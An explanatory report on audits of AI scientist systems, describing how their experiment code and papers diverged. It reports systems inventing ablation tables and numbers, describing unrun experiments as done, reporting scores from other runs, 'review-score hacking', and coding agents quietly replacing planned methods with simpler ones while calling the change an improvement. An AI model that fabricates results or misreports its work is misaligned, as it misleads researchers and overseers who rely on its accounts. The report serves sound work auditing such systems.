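# Audits of AI scientist systems that found incorrect or unfaithful experiment code

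## What is an AI scientist system, and how can its code be silently wrong?

An AI scientist system is software built on language models that carries a study from an idea through code and experiments to a finished paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, a program from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners that wrote complete machine-learning papers for less than $15 each. Other groups followed, and the volume grew. One later system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours of continuous operation, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

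In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) define a wider class that includes any system driven by a language model that carries out at least one stage of research and picks its own next action within that stage. AI scientist systems are the members of that class that cover the whole research process. Most of them do machine-learning research, because its experiments run entirely on a computer. This also makes their papers unusually easy to check, at least in principle, because anyone who has the code behind a result can read it and run it again.

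A program can finish and print a plausible number without having done what the paper describes, so it is important to check the code. Lu and colleagues, who developed The AI Scientist, warned from the start that their system may implement an idea incorrectly, which "can be difficult to catch". They advised people to inspect the implementation by hand before trusting the results.

### One run, from idea to paper

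In an invented example, an AI scientist system proposes that a classifier, here a program that recognises crop diseases in photographs, would do better if its training penalised mistakes on rare diseases more heavily. The study needs three separate sets of photographs. The classifier learns from the training data. The system uses the validation data to compare settings during the work, and leaves the test data untouched until the end, when they give the final score. The baseline is the ordinary classifier, without the extra penalty, that the new one has to beat. An ablation repeats the experiment with one component removed or altered to see how much that component contributes.

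*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of The AI Scientist in detail. The system has two versions. One edits a small working program that a human supplies as a template, and the other writes its program from scratch. In both, a language model first proposes a hypothesis and a plan, written in ordinary English, for testing it, and a literature search removes ideas too close to existing work. The next stage turns the plan into Python. The study can already go wrong here, because a model may write a working program that runs a slightly different experiment from the one planned.

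Then the system runs the code. In the template version, if the code crashes or times out, the error message goes back to a coding assistant, which gets up to four more attempts. In the template-free version, each attempt is a node in a branching search. If the code stops with an error, the node is labelled "buggy". If it finishes, a model that can read images checks the plots for problems such as missing legends, and a node that passes is labelled "non-buggy". Another model also critiques the code, but the label depends on the execution and the plots. The system in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) marks code as non-buggy once a result file appears. In both systems, the label means roughly that the code ran, not that it put the heavier penalty on the rare diseases.

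The system then chooses among its results. The template-free AI Scientist works through four stages: a preliminary version, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. At the end of each, a language model picks the most promising node, whose code becomes the starting point for the next stage. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a spread. The system of Miyai and colleagues revises its method, for up to 50 iterations, until a version beats the baseline. Procedures like these favour high scores, so a bug that inflates the score helps a version get selected just as much as a good idea does. Selection may therefore accumulate such bugs rather than just fail to remove them. It also leaves dozens of runs, each with its own score and slightly different code.

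The last step is writing the paper, and systems differ in what they give the writing model. In the template version of The AI Scientist, the model works from plots and from notes the system took after each experiment. Miyai and colleagues also provide the code of the final method, and they convert ablation results into tables automatically, which reduced copying errors. At the other extreme, the writing stages of AutoResearchClaw, a 23-stage pipeline, work from a summary of the experiment and have no access to the program's logic, according to *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The model then has to guess how the method works, and its guess will read as fluently as a true description. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer scores the paper using the PDF, without the code.

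### Five kinds of fault

Suppose the crop-disease paper reports that the extra penalty raised test accuracy from 81 to 84 per cent.

The code may have crashed. For example, a misspelt file name stops the program, Python prints an error, and the system repairs the code or gives up on the idea. This wastes money but seldom misleads a reader. The distinction between a crash and a silent failure is not always clear, though. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, includes a case where scripts ran to completion without any error but produced no output.

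The code can also run but compute the wrong thing. Suppose the program lists the diseases alphabetically but the penalties in order of rarity, so the heavy penalties apply to whichever diseases share their positions in the list. Training finishes and accuracy comes out at 84, perhaps by luck. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, call this silent incorrect computation, meaning valid code whose output is plausible but inaccurate. They gave an agent cosmology calculations with reference solutions, which let them sort each attempt into one of four classes: no valid output, wrong input parameters, acceptable parameters but a wrong numerical result, and correct. An attempt counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5 out of 1 on both the parameters and the numbers. A new research result has no reference solution, so this fault is the hardest of the five to establish.

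A paper can also misdescribe sound code. Here the program sets each penalty by a fixed formula, while the paper describes penalties that the model learns during training. The 84 is genuine, but a reader who rebuilds the method from the paper will build something else. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, distinguish three kinds of mismatch: the code can follow a different logic from the text, the text can omit an important component of the code, or the code can lack a step that the text describes. They exclude ordinary bugs, as well as differences in default settings if a user can switch the code to the paper's settings.

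An auditor who has only the paper and the code cannot always tell whether the computation is wrong or the description is false. In the mix-up over the order of the diseases, the paper and the code do not match, and the auditor needs the original plan or the log to see which one departed from what was intended. The paper and the code can also match and both be wrong. If several photographs show the same leaf and the program splits the photographs at random, near-copies of the training examples end up in the test data and the score comes out too high. The paper may describe the random split accurately, so comparing its method section with the code would not reveal the error.

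The 84 might be a real score from a different run. For example, the final code might score 82, but the table might report the 84 from an ablation with larger photographs. Meng and colleagues traced errors of this sort in the template-free AI Scientist to the step where the writing model receives summaries from all four stages of the search at once. The model can then report a score from a node whose code differs from the final solution's.

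A reported number may also come from no run at all. The paper also says the method gained three points on a set of tomato photographs that no program ever loaded. Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that an early version of The AI Scientist's writing prompt required ablation studies in every paper, and that the system sometimes made up the whole table when it had not run any.

Of these five, only the crash produces a signal. Strictly, "silent error" describes only the wrong computation, where the program is at fault but still finishes. With the false description, the borrowed number and the invented number, the program may be fine and the fault lies in the paper. But a reader of the PDF can't tell any of these four from an honest result.

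A poorly designed experiment does not count as silently wrong code if the code implements it faithfully. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, sorts failures by stage. It assigns a missing control condition to planning, a bug that corrupts the results to implementation, a run on too few samples to execution, and a misread trend to analysis. An audit that counts all of these will report more faulty papers than one that looks only for code that departs from the paper's text.

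The four silent faults also call for different evidence. Searching the logs exposes the invented number, because no run ever produced it. The borrowed number does appear in a log, so finding that fault requires re-running the submitted code, a check known as score verification, which gives 82 instead of 84. Re-running the code doesn't expose the false description, which can only be found by comparing the text with the code. It doesn't expose the wrong computation either, since the same code gives the same wrong number every time. Tracing numbers to their sources can find a report that disagrees with its results file or log, but not a result that is wrong consistently in all three. Dong (2026) makes the same distinction in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*.

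How much of this an outsider can attempt depends on the artifacts, which are everything a run produces besides the paper. Logs show the sequence of steps and the intermediate outputs, including attempts that never reached the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) argue that journals and conferences should require logs along with the code. Many developers release only the code. Ding and colleagues examined 24 systems and found that 83% came with code and 38% with random seeds or execution traces.

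### What gets counted

"What share of the papers is faulty?" sounds like one question, but the answer moves with the thing counted. Take another invented set. A system tries 16 ideas. Six never get past crashing code, and ten become papers, resting on 50 runs in all. Two reviewers with access to the code read each paper, which makes 20 reviews. Six papers are clean. The other four look like this:

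- Paper A has code that computes the wrong thing, in all four of its runs. Both reviewers file a formal integrity flag.
- Paper B describes a method that its code does not carry out. One reviewer flags it, and the other mentions it in a comment without filing a flag.
- Paper C takes its main score from a different run. One reviewer mentions this in a comment, and the other misses it.
- Paper D describes the wrong method and contains six invented numbers in a secondary table. Both reviewers flag it.

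That makes ten separate findings, seven of them in paper D.

| What an auditor might report | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with any silent fault | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Papers whose method section does not match the code (A, B, D) | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Papers whose code computes the wrong thing (A) | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Papers whose main score fails a re-run (C) | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Ideas that ended in a faulty paper | 4 of 16 | 25% |
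| Runs with a wrong computation | 4 of 50 | 8% |
| Reviews with a formal flag | 5 of 20 | 25% |
| Reviews with a flag or a critical comment | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Findings that are invented numbers | 6 of 10 | 60% |

Every row is true of the same ten papers. "Ten faults in ten papers" would also be correct, but it suggests that every paper has a fault. Paper A passes the re-run, though it is arguably the worst of the ten.

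Real audits differ in these ways. Meng and colleagues count method descriptions by paper, with 15 papers per system, but they count invented references by bibliography entry, with 159 to 337 entries per system. The reviewers in *FARS* (2026) wrote 282 reviews containing both formal integrity marks and free text. The marks and the text give different rates, and neither rate is a share of papers.

A fault rate depends as much on which papers are checked as on the unit counted. Using the language model GPT-4o and a template on diffusion models (a kind of generative model), The AI Scientist (2024) produced 51 ideas. Of these, 41 passed the novelty filter, 17 got through their experiments and 16 became papers. A fault rate over the 16 papers leaves out everything that failed visibly before that point. Developers often select further. Before submitting three papers to a workshop, Lu and colleagues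 filtered the output by hand at every stage, and one of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Miyai and colleagues generated 18 papers and picked three for close evaluation, also after looking at the code. Faults should be rarer in such a selection than in the system's ordinary output, but the selected papers alone are not enough to tell by how much.

### Who does the checking

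An independent audit is done by people who did not build the system and have no rival system to promote. A developer-run audit is done by the builders of the system or of a competitor. A system's own developers can usually see more than outsiders, because they have every log, including those of abandoned runs. They have little reason to make up faults in their own system, but they may have reason to stop looking early. Developers auditing a competitor's system may instead have reason to look hard for faults, or even to make them up.

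Lu and colleagues had their own team review the three workshop papers, and the *Nature* article has eight authors, six of whom are employees of Sakana AI or consultants to it. Meng and colleagues, at Google, built the system ScientistOne and put it through the same checks as four competing systems. They had to adapt the competitors to run them on a common set of tasks, which for two systems meant patching between 16 and 19 source files. Some faults may therefore come from the adaptation, so Meng and colleagues advise leaving The AI Scientist out of the comparison on two of their four checks.

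A language model acting as auditor may also have a kind of conflict of interest. Dong designed an auditing tool that will not run if its user names the same company's models as both writer and auditor. Dong's premise is that a model reading its own vendor's work is "an interested reader".

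## What did outside testers find in Sakana's AI Scientist?

Joeran Beel and Moritz Baumgart of the University of Siegen and Min-Yen Kan of the National University of Singapore were the first outsiders to publish a systematic test of The AI Scientist. They had no connection to Sakana. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) describes what happened when they installed the system, gave it a research topic and examined its output. They posted the study in February 2025 and published a journal version, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, later that year.

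They tested the template version with the May 2024 release of GPT-4o. Baumgart, then a third-year undergraduate, installed the system and wrote the code. The template was a program of about 250 lines that predicts how a person would rate a film they haven't seen. It uses MovieLens-100k, a public collection of 100,000 film ratings, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Its score is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical gap between predicted and actual ratings, so lower is better. The testers instructed the AI Scientist to find new ways to make this program use less energy.

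The testers supplied two ideas and the system generated ten more. The experiments for five of the twelve never ran. The coding assistant often cycled through flawed versions of the same program until its attempts ran out. The system turned the other seven ideas into papers, at a total cost of $42 in model fees.

Four of those seven papers contained incorrect or invented numerical results. Beel and colleagues mention discrepancies in performance figures and in hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate). They don't describe the errors in each paper, so a reader can't tell which numbers came from the wrong run and which were invented. The experiment code may also have been correct even where the numbers in the paper were wrong.

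The numbers in one paper may all be genuine, but they don't support its claim that its algorithm saves energy. The paper cited a lower RMSE and a training time that fell from 116 seconds to 115, while memory use went up. It did not discuss whether a one-second difference was meaningful.

### An advantage that could not exist

The clearest case of silently wrong code in the study involves cross-validation, a standard way of measuring how good a model is. In k-fold cross-validation, the experimenter splits the data into k equal parts and trains the model k times, each time leaving out a different part to test on. The average of the k test scores is the estimate of how good the model is. With ten parts, the model must be trained ten times, which uses a lot of electricity.

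One of the two ideas that the testers gave the system was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel and Baumgart had helped to develop the year before. Instead of a fixed k, it uses a number e, which the program chooses or adjusts to suit the case. The method is meant to produce about the same estimate with fewer rounds and less energy.

The plan was to test e-fold cross-validation with e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the code kept e at 2 throughout. Although it ran without an error, its results could not show the effect of changing e. The system also failed to re-run the baseline, ordinary k-fold cross-validation, yet it presented e-fold as the better performer.

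That claim can't be right, because cross-validation measures a model and does not improve it. Running fewer rounds saves computation but can't make the model better. The measured score may still come out better by chance, which may have happened here. In the first posted version of their study, *An Evaluation of Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), the testers suggested that the apparent gain came from statistical noise or a faulty baseline run. Nobody could tell which without running the baseline again.

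Neither verifying the score nor tracing the number back to the log would have exposed this, because e would still be 2. Finding the fault required comparing the code with the plan, or knowing the method well enough to see that the result was impossible. Beel and Baumgart were unusually likely to recognize the impossible result because the method was partly their own. They didn't have that advantage with the other six papers, where a wrong result that looked reasonable would have been much easier to miss.

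It's less clear whether this paper also misdescribed its method, because Beel and colleagues report the plan and what the code did, but not how the finished paper described the experiment. If the paper described the experiment as covering all four values of e, it had a method-code mismatch as well as the wrong computation.

### How little the code changed

The testers also measured how much the coding assistant altered the template. It could revise the program up to five times per idea. These are the net changes in the number of characters, starting from a template of 6,260, for the seven ideas that ran:

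| Idea | 1st revision | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-fold cross-validation | +818 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adaptive learning rate | +95 | +766 | +407 | +28 | +1 |
| Dynamic factor adjustment | +538 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Green metrics | +168 | +97 | +162 | +176 | −18 |
| Quantised training | +1,173 | −36 | +17 | +258 | +169 |
| Time-aware early stopping | +392 | +4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse-aware training | +524 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

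The average first revision added 529 characters, or about 8% of the template. The averages for later revisions were 118, 83, 66 and 21 characters. The testers' abstract gives 8% as the average for every iteration, but by their own figures that is true only of the first.

Many good experiments need only a line or two of new code, so small edits are not a fault. In four of the seven cases, though, the program's length hardly changed after the first revision, which matters more for silent errors. It suggests that the assistant seldom went back to the code once it ran. If so, a mistake in the first revision would usually have stayed there.

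The e-fold row fits that reading, with 818 characters added at once and then four zeros. But the zeros alone don't prove that e stayed at 2, because they are net counts, and replacing a "2" with a "3" doesn't change a program's length. Confirming that e stayed at 2 would require reading the code.

A few months later, Papoyan (2025), a student at Beel's university, repeated the test in *AI Scientist in Practice*, using the same release of GPT-4o and the same film ratings. Three of the eight runs failed, which is close to the earlier failure rate (38% against 42%), and the code changed even less, by 0 to 0.3% per iteration. So the crashes and small edits look like stable features of that version, at least on this kind of task.

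The replication adds much less on silent errors. Papoyan read all five finished papers and found missing plots, thin reference lists and no statistical tests. The method included checking whether the numbers in each abstract matched the tables, but the results section doesn't give the outcome, and the replication doesn't report that anyone compared the papers with the code. Papoyan's summaries mostly accept the gains the papers report. One says that a new way of initialising the model "significantly improved accuracy". That may well be true, but someone who read the e-fold paper in the same way could have written a similar sentence about it.

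### A reviewer that rejected nearly everything

The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers from the first test. It often complained that the research used a single small dataset, which was the testers' choice, and it raised some other fair points, such as weak theoretical justification. But it overlooked the flawed results, missing sections and repeated text, and Beel and colleagues write that it identified none of the truly serious issues they had found.

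The testers then gave the reviewer ten papers by human authors, five that a conference had accepted and five that it had rejected. The reviewer rejected nine and accepted only one, which the conference had rejected. The testers say the nine included four of the conference's accepted papers, but these figures imply that it included all five. Ten papers is a small sample, but a reviewer with this record would probably have rejected the seven AI-generated papers whether their code was right or wrong.

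Sakana's team has since reported much better results with a reviewer built on a newer model, o4-mini. According to Lu and colleagues, it predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with one another. That comparison covers only which papers to accept. It doesn't test whether the reviewer can notice a coding error such as a variable stuck at 2, and the reviewer never receives the code.

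### How much the first test can establish

Beel and colleagues give an example of silently wrong code but do not say how many of the seven papers were affected. They write that there are "many more similar examples" in their public code repository, but they neither count nor describe them in their article. The number of affected papers could therefore be anywhere from one to all seven.

The testers found incorrect or invented numbers in four of the seven papers, but this is not a count of papers with faulty experiment code. They don't say whether the e-fold paper was one of the four. The sample is also very small. Even if the seven papers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 18% to 90%. They weren't independent, because all seven were developed from the same short program.

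The testers acknowledge most of the study's limitations, including that they used one dataset, one research area, one template and fixed starting ideas. The first version of the study also mentions manual adaptations to get the software running on their hardware, which they later dropped from the list of limitations. GPT-4o was several generations behind the best models by late 2026, and a newer model might not have left e at 2, or might have made a subtler mistake.

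The reply on record from Sakana's team addresses charges of unattributed borrowing, not the e-fold result. According to Beel (2025), in a blog post about a news feature in *Nature*, the team argued that many of the missing citations were omissions of a kind that human authors commonly make. The team's March 2026 research article in *Nature* does not cite the Siegen and Singapore study, but it lists "incorrect implementations of the main idea" and errors in experimental implementation among the system's common failure modes. So the developers, who also did some code checks of their own, don't dispute that this kind of fault occurs, though they may disagree about how often.

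### The second version, as a competitor saw it

The template-free AI Scientist, often called AI-Scientist-v2, writes its experiment code from scratch, so the code and the paper have more ways to differ. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026), by a group led from Xiamen University in China, provides some examples. The group ran AI-Scientist-v2 as a comparison for its own system, SAGE, which is designed mainly to recover from failed experiments.

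The testers chose twelve topics in advance: six in machine learning, two in statistics, two in quantum computing, and one each in biology and particle physics. Every system used the same underlying language model, budget and hardware. Claude Opus 4.8, a language model, then scored each submission without knowing which system had produced it. It had the paper, the complete code and the results file, so it could in principle check whether the method section matched the code that had run.

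One AI-Scientist-v2 paper described a pipeline built on MadGraph and Pythia, two programs that physicists use to simulate particle collisions. The code used neither program and instead fitted a simple formula to labels it had generated itself. A good fit would show only that the code can recover its own made-up labels, and would not be evidence about real or properly simulated collisions.

Another paper described simulating quantum circuits with a noise model in Qiskit, a software library. The code used a different library, PennyLane, and no such noise model. The change of library may be harmless, because both can simulate the same circuits. Leaving out the noise model is more serious, because real quantum computers make frequent errors and a noise model imitates them. The code simulated an idealised machine, but a reader would think the method had been tested with those errors included.

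Ma and colleagues call this the method-provenance gap. In this report's terms, both are method-code mismatches. The code may have worked as written and the scores may be real, but they come from a different experiment than the one the paper describes.

These two cases are also examples, and the group does not report how many of the AI-Scientist-v2 papers had such a mismatch. Unlike Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who ran controlled tests on the same version, the group was not measuring one particular fault. It also does not say whether a person confirmed the two cases after the automated review. The group recruited three human experts, but they reviewed only the six machine-learning topics, where they had the relevant training, and did not check the physics and quantum papers.

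SAGE's developers also had a motive to favor their own system, since they were auditing a competitor. In their headline result, SAGE won by 52.0 points to 48.2 out of 100.

Two things count in its favour. First, SAGE scored slightly lower than AI-Scientist-v2 (34.6 against 39.2) on the part of the score that covers this fault, which measures whether the paper's numbers and methods have a basis in the code and results. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to noise in the judging. Second, they report the same kind of mismatch in their own system. One SAGE paper named Friedman-1, an artificial dataset generated from a known formula, when the code had used California Housing, a set of real house prices.

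SAGE made that mistake despite a safeguard against false reporting. After the system drafts a paper, a filter compares every number in the tables with the values the experiments produced and replaces any it can't match with dashes. The filter doesn't check the prose, so the text can name the wrong dataset even when the score in the table is genuine. SAGE also borrows its writing stages from AutoResearchClaw, and Meng and colleagues found that AutoResearchClaw's writing model has no access to the program's logic. That would explain why the text named the wrong dataset, although Ma and colleagues don't trace the cause.

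Their records of SAGE's runs also include wrong computations that the system caught before it wrote the paper. In a statistics experiment, the code was supposed to compare several conditions but never varied them, much like the stuck e, and bit-for-bit identical outputs revealed the error. In a forecasting experiment, the code divided by the wrong quantity when calculating a standard measure of forecast error. The measure compares a forecast with a naive one that repeats the previous season, so a value of 1 means the forecast is no better than the naive one. The system flagged the resulting values of 23 and 49 as implausible, but the same bug would have looked like a modest success if it had produced 0.9.

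## What have developers reported about their own systems' code?

Besides the group behind SAGE, four teams have published what they found when they read their own systems' code. They are Sakana's team, which has done it for both versions of The AI Scientist, and teams at the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Tokyo and the research group Lossfunk. They describe individual faults in great detail but weren't trying to measure how often the code is wrong.

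### Sakana's first version

In 2024, Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with four language models on three templates, producing 290 completed papers. They discuss ten of these and examine one in depth.

That paper is about diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. The AI Scientist proposed running two networks side by side, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail, with the detail network working on an enlarged version of the input. The team checked the main results against the logs, and the numbers matched exactly.

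The program did not effectively enlarge the data, though. It turned each data point's two coordinates into four numbers, then passed only the first two to the detail network and ignored the rest. The team's printed code also defines a "downscale" layer that the program never uses, which they don't mention. They list as a strength that the code "matches the experimental description", about a page before they describe the enlargement fault.

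The method still beat the baseline on one dataset by 12.8%. Lu and colleagues think it may have worked because the two networks learned to specialise, which has little to do with upscaling. The paper's explanation for the score was therefore probably wrong, but re-running the code would have confirmed the score without revealing the problem. They add that noticing the problem took some knowledge of the field. On this point, the built-in reviewer only requested more detail about the upscaling.

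The same paper reported that the experiments ran on V100 graphics cards, but they ran on H100s. It also described an increase in an error score from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although a lower score is better.

The team's notes on the other nine papers are much shorter, but one of those papers may have a worse fault. It proposed a language model that learns different writing styles, but the style labels used in training appear to have been random and to have changed at every step. A model can't learn anything about style from random labels. The paper didn't explain how the labels were produced, and its results were still good, perhaps because the new model was bigger.

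Lu and colleagues also warn about a bug that makes results look better than they are. The language-modelling template trains a model to predict the next character of a text, and a few of the system's ideas let the model see information from the characters it was supposed to predict. This lowers the error without improving the model. In other cases, the system changed how it measured error but compared the result with a baseline measured the old way.

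Lu and colleagues give no exact counts for any of this, only words like "sometimes" and "a few". They picked the ten papers to show what the system could do, so even an exact count of the faults in them would be weak evidence about the other 280.

### The three workshop papers

The self-review of the second version is much more thorough. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) includes all three papers that the team submitted to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with margin comments and a separate review of each paper's code. Three members of the team checked the code. The workshop's reviewers scored one paper high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

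That paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a network generalise to combinations it hasn't seen. The network read short arithmetic expressions, such as 3+4, and had to give the answer. According to the paper, the test set consisted of 200 expressions "not seen during training".

The code did not prevent the training and test sets from sharing expressions. It built each expression at random from an operator and two digits between 1 and 9. With addition and multiplication, only 162 expressions are possible (81 per operator), but the training set alone had 1,000 entries. The team generated the data ten times with those two operators and found that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

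The true overlap was almost certainly higher than 57%. In 1,000 random draws from 162 expressions, the chance of missing any particular one is about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression will also be in the training data. The 57% probably comes from counting repeated test expressions only once. A test set of 200 random draws contains about 115 different expressions, which is 57% of 200.

This overlap nearly invalidates a paper about unseen combinations, because the test included almost none. The paper's conclusion that the penalty doesn't help may be true, but the experiment gives hardly any evidence either way. Yamada and colleagues write that the overlap "could significantly affect the reliability of the results", but still rate the paper as technically sound. They also re-ran part of the code and got test accuracies of 85% and 100% for two versions of the network, in line with the paper,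 so it would have passed score verification.

The paper also misdescribed the penalty. The network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. It first converts each symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is the same wherever the symbol appears. According to the paper, the penalty discouraged large changes in the hidden state, but in the code it acted on the embeddings. It therefore pulled the embedding of "3" towards that of "+" and put no direct limit on how the hidden state changed.

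Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as unclear wording, since embeddings are technically a hidden layer too. But the workshop's reviewers took "hidden state" in its usual sense, so they were discussing a method that the code didn't contain. One of them liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state and gave the paper 7 out of 10, and the reviewers wanted a better justification for penalising changes in it.

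The second paper studied calibration, which is whether a model that claims to be 80% confident is right about 80% of the time. It reported that temperature scaling, a standard way of correcting a model's confidence after training, gave "limited improvements". The system had written code for temperature scaling but never ran it. The team suspects that the writing model saw the plan and the code and treated the experiment as completed. AutoResearchClaw does not give its writing model access to the code, but such access is evidently not enough to prevent false descriptions.

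The second paper also got other details wrong. It reported 100 passes through the training data when the code made 20 or 30, and a calibration error of 0.35 when its own figure showed about 0.24. But the function that computed the calibration error was correct. The team tested it against a standard software library and got the same answers, which is better evidence than reading the code.

The third paper, on detecting crop pests in photographs, claimed to study "multi-dataset training", which would normally mean training one model on several datasets. The final code trained a separate model on each. Earlier in the search, the system had written code to train one model on all three extra datasets, but it didn't run successfully. Yamada and colleagues think the system would probably have chosen that version if it had worked. Instead, the system kept a program that ran, and the paper kept the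 original description.

One mistake in the pest paper arose because human researchers had downloaded the photographs and kept only a tenth of them to save time. The paper reported the full 25,126 images, but the experiments used about 2,500.

All three papers described something that their code did not do. The mismatches vary in importance, and three papers is a small sample, but the team had selected these papers. It chose three of the system's roughly 40 ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each. Correct code was one of the selection criteria, so the team either applied it loosely or found most of the problems after choosing.

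In their 2026 *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues list implementation errors among the system's common failures but give no rate for them. The main text doesn't mention the overlap between training and test data, and it refers readers to the supplement for the analysis of the three papers. Lu and colleagues argue that such problems may soon become rarer because AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks. That is plausible, and AI has improved a great deal since the team generated these papers. But the article's evidence of improvement is that papers written with newer models get higher scores from the built-in reviewer. That reviewer isn't given the code, so its scores can't show whether the code has become more faithful.

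### How CodeScientist's 19 discoveries became six

Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *CodeScientist*, come closest to a count. Their system, built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, runs experiments on language-model agents that act in virtual environments such as text-based games. It put its results through several filters:

- A human expert picked 50 ideas from about 2,000 that the system had generated, and added short comments to each.
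- The system tried every idea five times. Of these 250 runs, 41% finished successfully.
- A language model flagged 19 of the 50 ideas because at least one of the five runs had produced an interesting result.
- Three outside researchers read the papers, without the code, and rated their soundness and novelty. Thirteen papers passed with a majority of them.
- One of the system's developers read the code and logs for the flagged ideas and repeated the experiments with more samples. This reviewer rejected seven of the thirteen, which left six.

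Most of the papers that the outside researchers rejected had weak experiments. In three of the six, the supposed advance was that a new agent did better than one acting at random.

The seven papers that failed at the last step are more relevant here, because experts had already read them and found them acceptable. Three reported an advantage that disappeared with more samples. This isn't surprising, since one promising run out of five was enough to flag an idea, and some runs will look promising by luck. Another three had experiments that were too simple or methods that weren't really new. Only one had code that clearly did something different from what the paper described.

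In that case, an agent was supposed to build a graph of its surroundings, check the graph for mistakes and use it to decide what to do. The paper reported that this agent beat one that skipped the checking. The code did build the graph, but neither agent used it. Both chose their actions at random, so any difference between them was luck. Two of the three outside reviewers had rated the paper as sound, and all three had found it at least somewhat novel.

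Jansen and colleagues count two major implementation errors among the 19. The other appears to be an experiment that compared environments built from templates with environments built "manually". Both kinds were written into the program in advance, so they were bound to come out equally good. The outside reviewers had already rejected that experiment.

Two out of 19 is 11%, but with so few cases, the true rate for papers like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 33%. The 11% is much lower than readers might expect from the team's summary, which reports that an internal code review rejected more than half of the potential discoveries (seven of 13). That review included repeating the experiments, and most of the seven were rejected for reasons other than unfaithful code.

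The 11% is probably too low, though. The programs averaged about 500 lines, and Jansen and colleagues say the fault may be in only one or a few of them, while the surrounding code does implement much of the claimed method. The unused graph is an example. They acknowledge that they may have missed some errors, so they call the six survivors "candidate discoveries". The reviewer also let some irregularities pass, such as testing on the training data, when they seemed unlikely to change the result.

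The human help at the start may also have made a difference. In a pilot, the team ran 100 ideas with no human selection or comments, and only two results passed the internal review. The other 98 mostly show that the system failed to find anything convincing, since crashed runs and runs with silently wrong code both count as failures here.

### Jr. AI Scientist's risk report

Miyai and colleagues published a list of the risks they ran into while building their system. They argue that earlier studies of failures, including the one by Beel and colleagues, lacked the developer's view and covered systems that predate modern coding agents. Their system uses Claude Code, one such agent, to edit real research programs that span several files.

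Miyai and co-authors were also well placed to judge the results. The system starts from an existing paper and its code and tries to improve on it, and they had written two of the three starting papers. Like Beel and Baumgart with e-fold cross-validation, they knew in advance how the method should behave. They searched the generated papers for invented content and released the papers with the team's annotations.

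The risk report describes problems such as misinterpreted results and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect. It also warns of "review-score hacking", or raising a paper's score without improving the research. A reviewer that sees only the text is easy to fool this way, because the writing model can respond to a comment about a missing experiment by describing one, even if no code ran.

This warning makes the team's main result less impressive. DeepReviewer, an automated reviewer, gave Jr. AI Scientist's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. The gap may well reflect better research, but better-written claims could also explain it.

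Miyai and colleagues have also described their system's procedure in two ways. In the abstract of the journal version, from February 2026, they write that the system "validates" its hypotheses "through rigorous experimentation". In another version of the paper, they write that it "iteratively experiments until improvements are achieved". The second description is closer to what the program does, since the improvement stage stops once a version it tests beats the baseline.

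### Implementation drift

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) followed four research ideas from the beginning, whereas most reports so far work backwards from finished papers. Six agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled planning and evaluation, while Claude Code wrote the programs and the text. Three of the four attempts failed.

All three failures involved what the developers call implementation drift. When a coding agent runs into an obstacle, it replaces the planned method with something simpler and more familiar instead of fixing the cause, and it may do this several times. The developers describe the result as "working code that superficially resembles the intended research contribution".

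Their clearest case is a project on world models, which are networks that learn to predict what will happen next in an environment. The study's whole purpose was to combine an existing world model with a planner that searches a tree of possible future actions before choosing one. The two would learn together, so that errors in planning would also improve the world model's predictions.

Training was so slow that the program hit its time limits after completing about 1% of the training steps. Claude Code treated the long running time as an error and rewrote the training program to use an actor-critic method, in which one part of the network picks an action and another estimates how good it is, with no tree search. The agent described the change as more efficient and more in line with cutting-edge research, but the new program could no longer test the idea.

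In a second world-model project, a mistake in the baseline led to a similar series of simplifications until nothing remained of the original proposal. The agents also had trouble recognising when a result was worthless. In one evaluation, they announced that a hypothesis had been validated when the prediction error was exactly zero and the only rewards in the data were dummy values, which probably took no skill to predict. In another case, the system still compared new methods with a baseline that had scored 95% below its published level.

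Drift turns a visible crash or time-out into a hidden fault. The agent gets the program running again, but the new code no longer matches the plan, and the change shows only when the two are compared. Sakana's pest-detection paper seems to have gone wrong in much the same way when the system fell back on code that ran.

Trehan and Chopra's three failures never became misleading papers, largely because humans stopped most of the failed experiments instead of leaving the decision to the system's revision agent. Otherwise, at least one of the programs that had drifted from their plans might have been written up in a finished paper. That paper would have been false if the writing model had described the plan instead of the final code.

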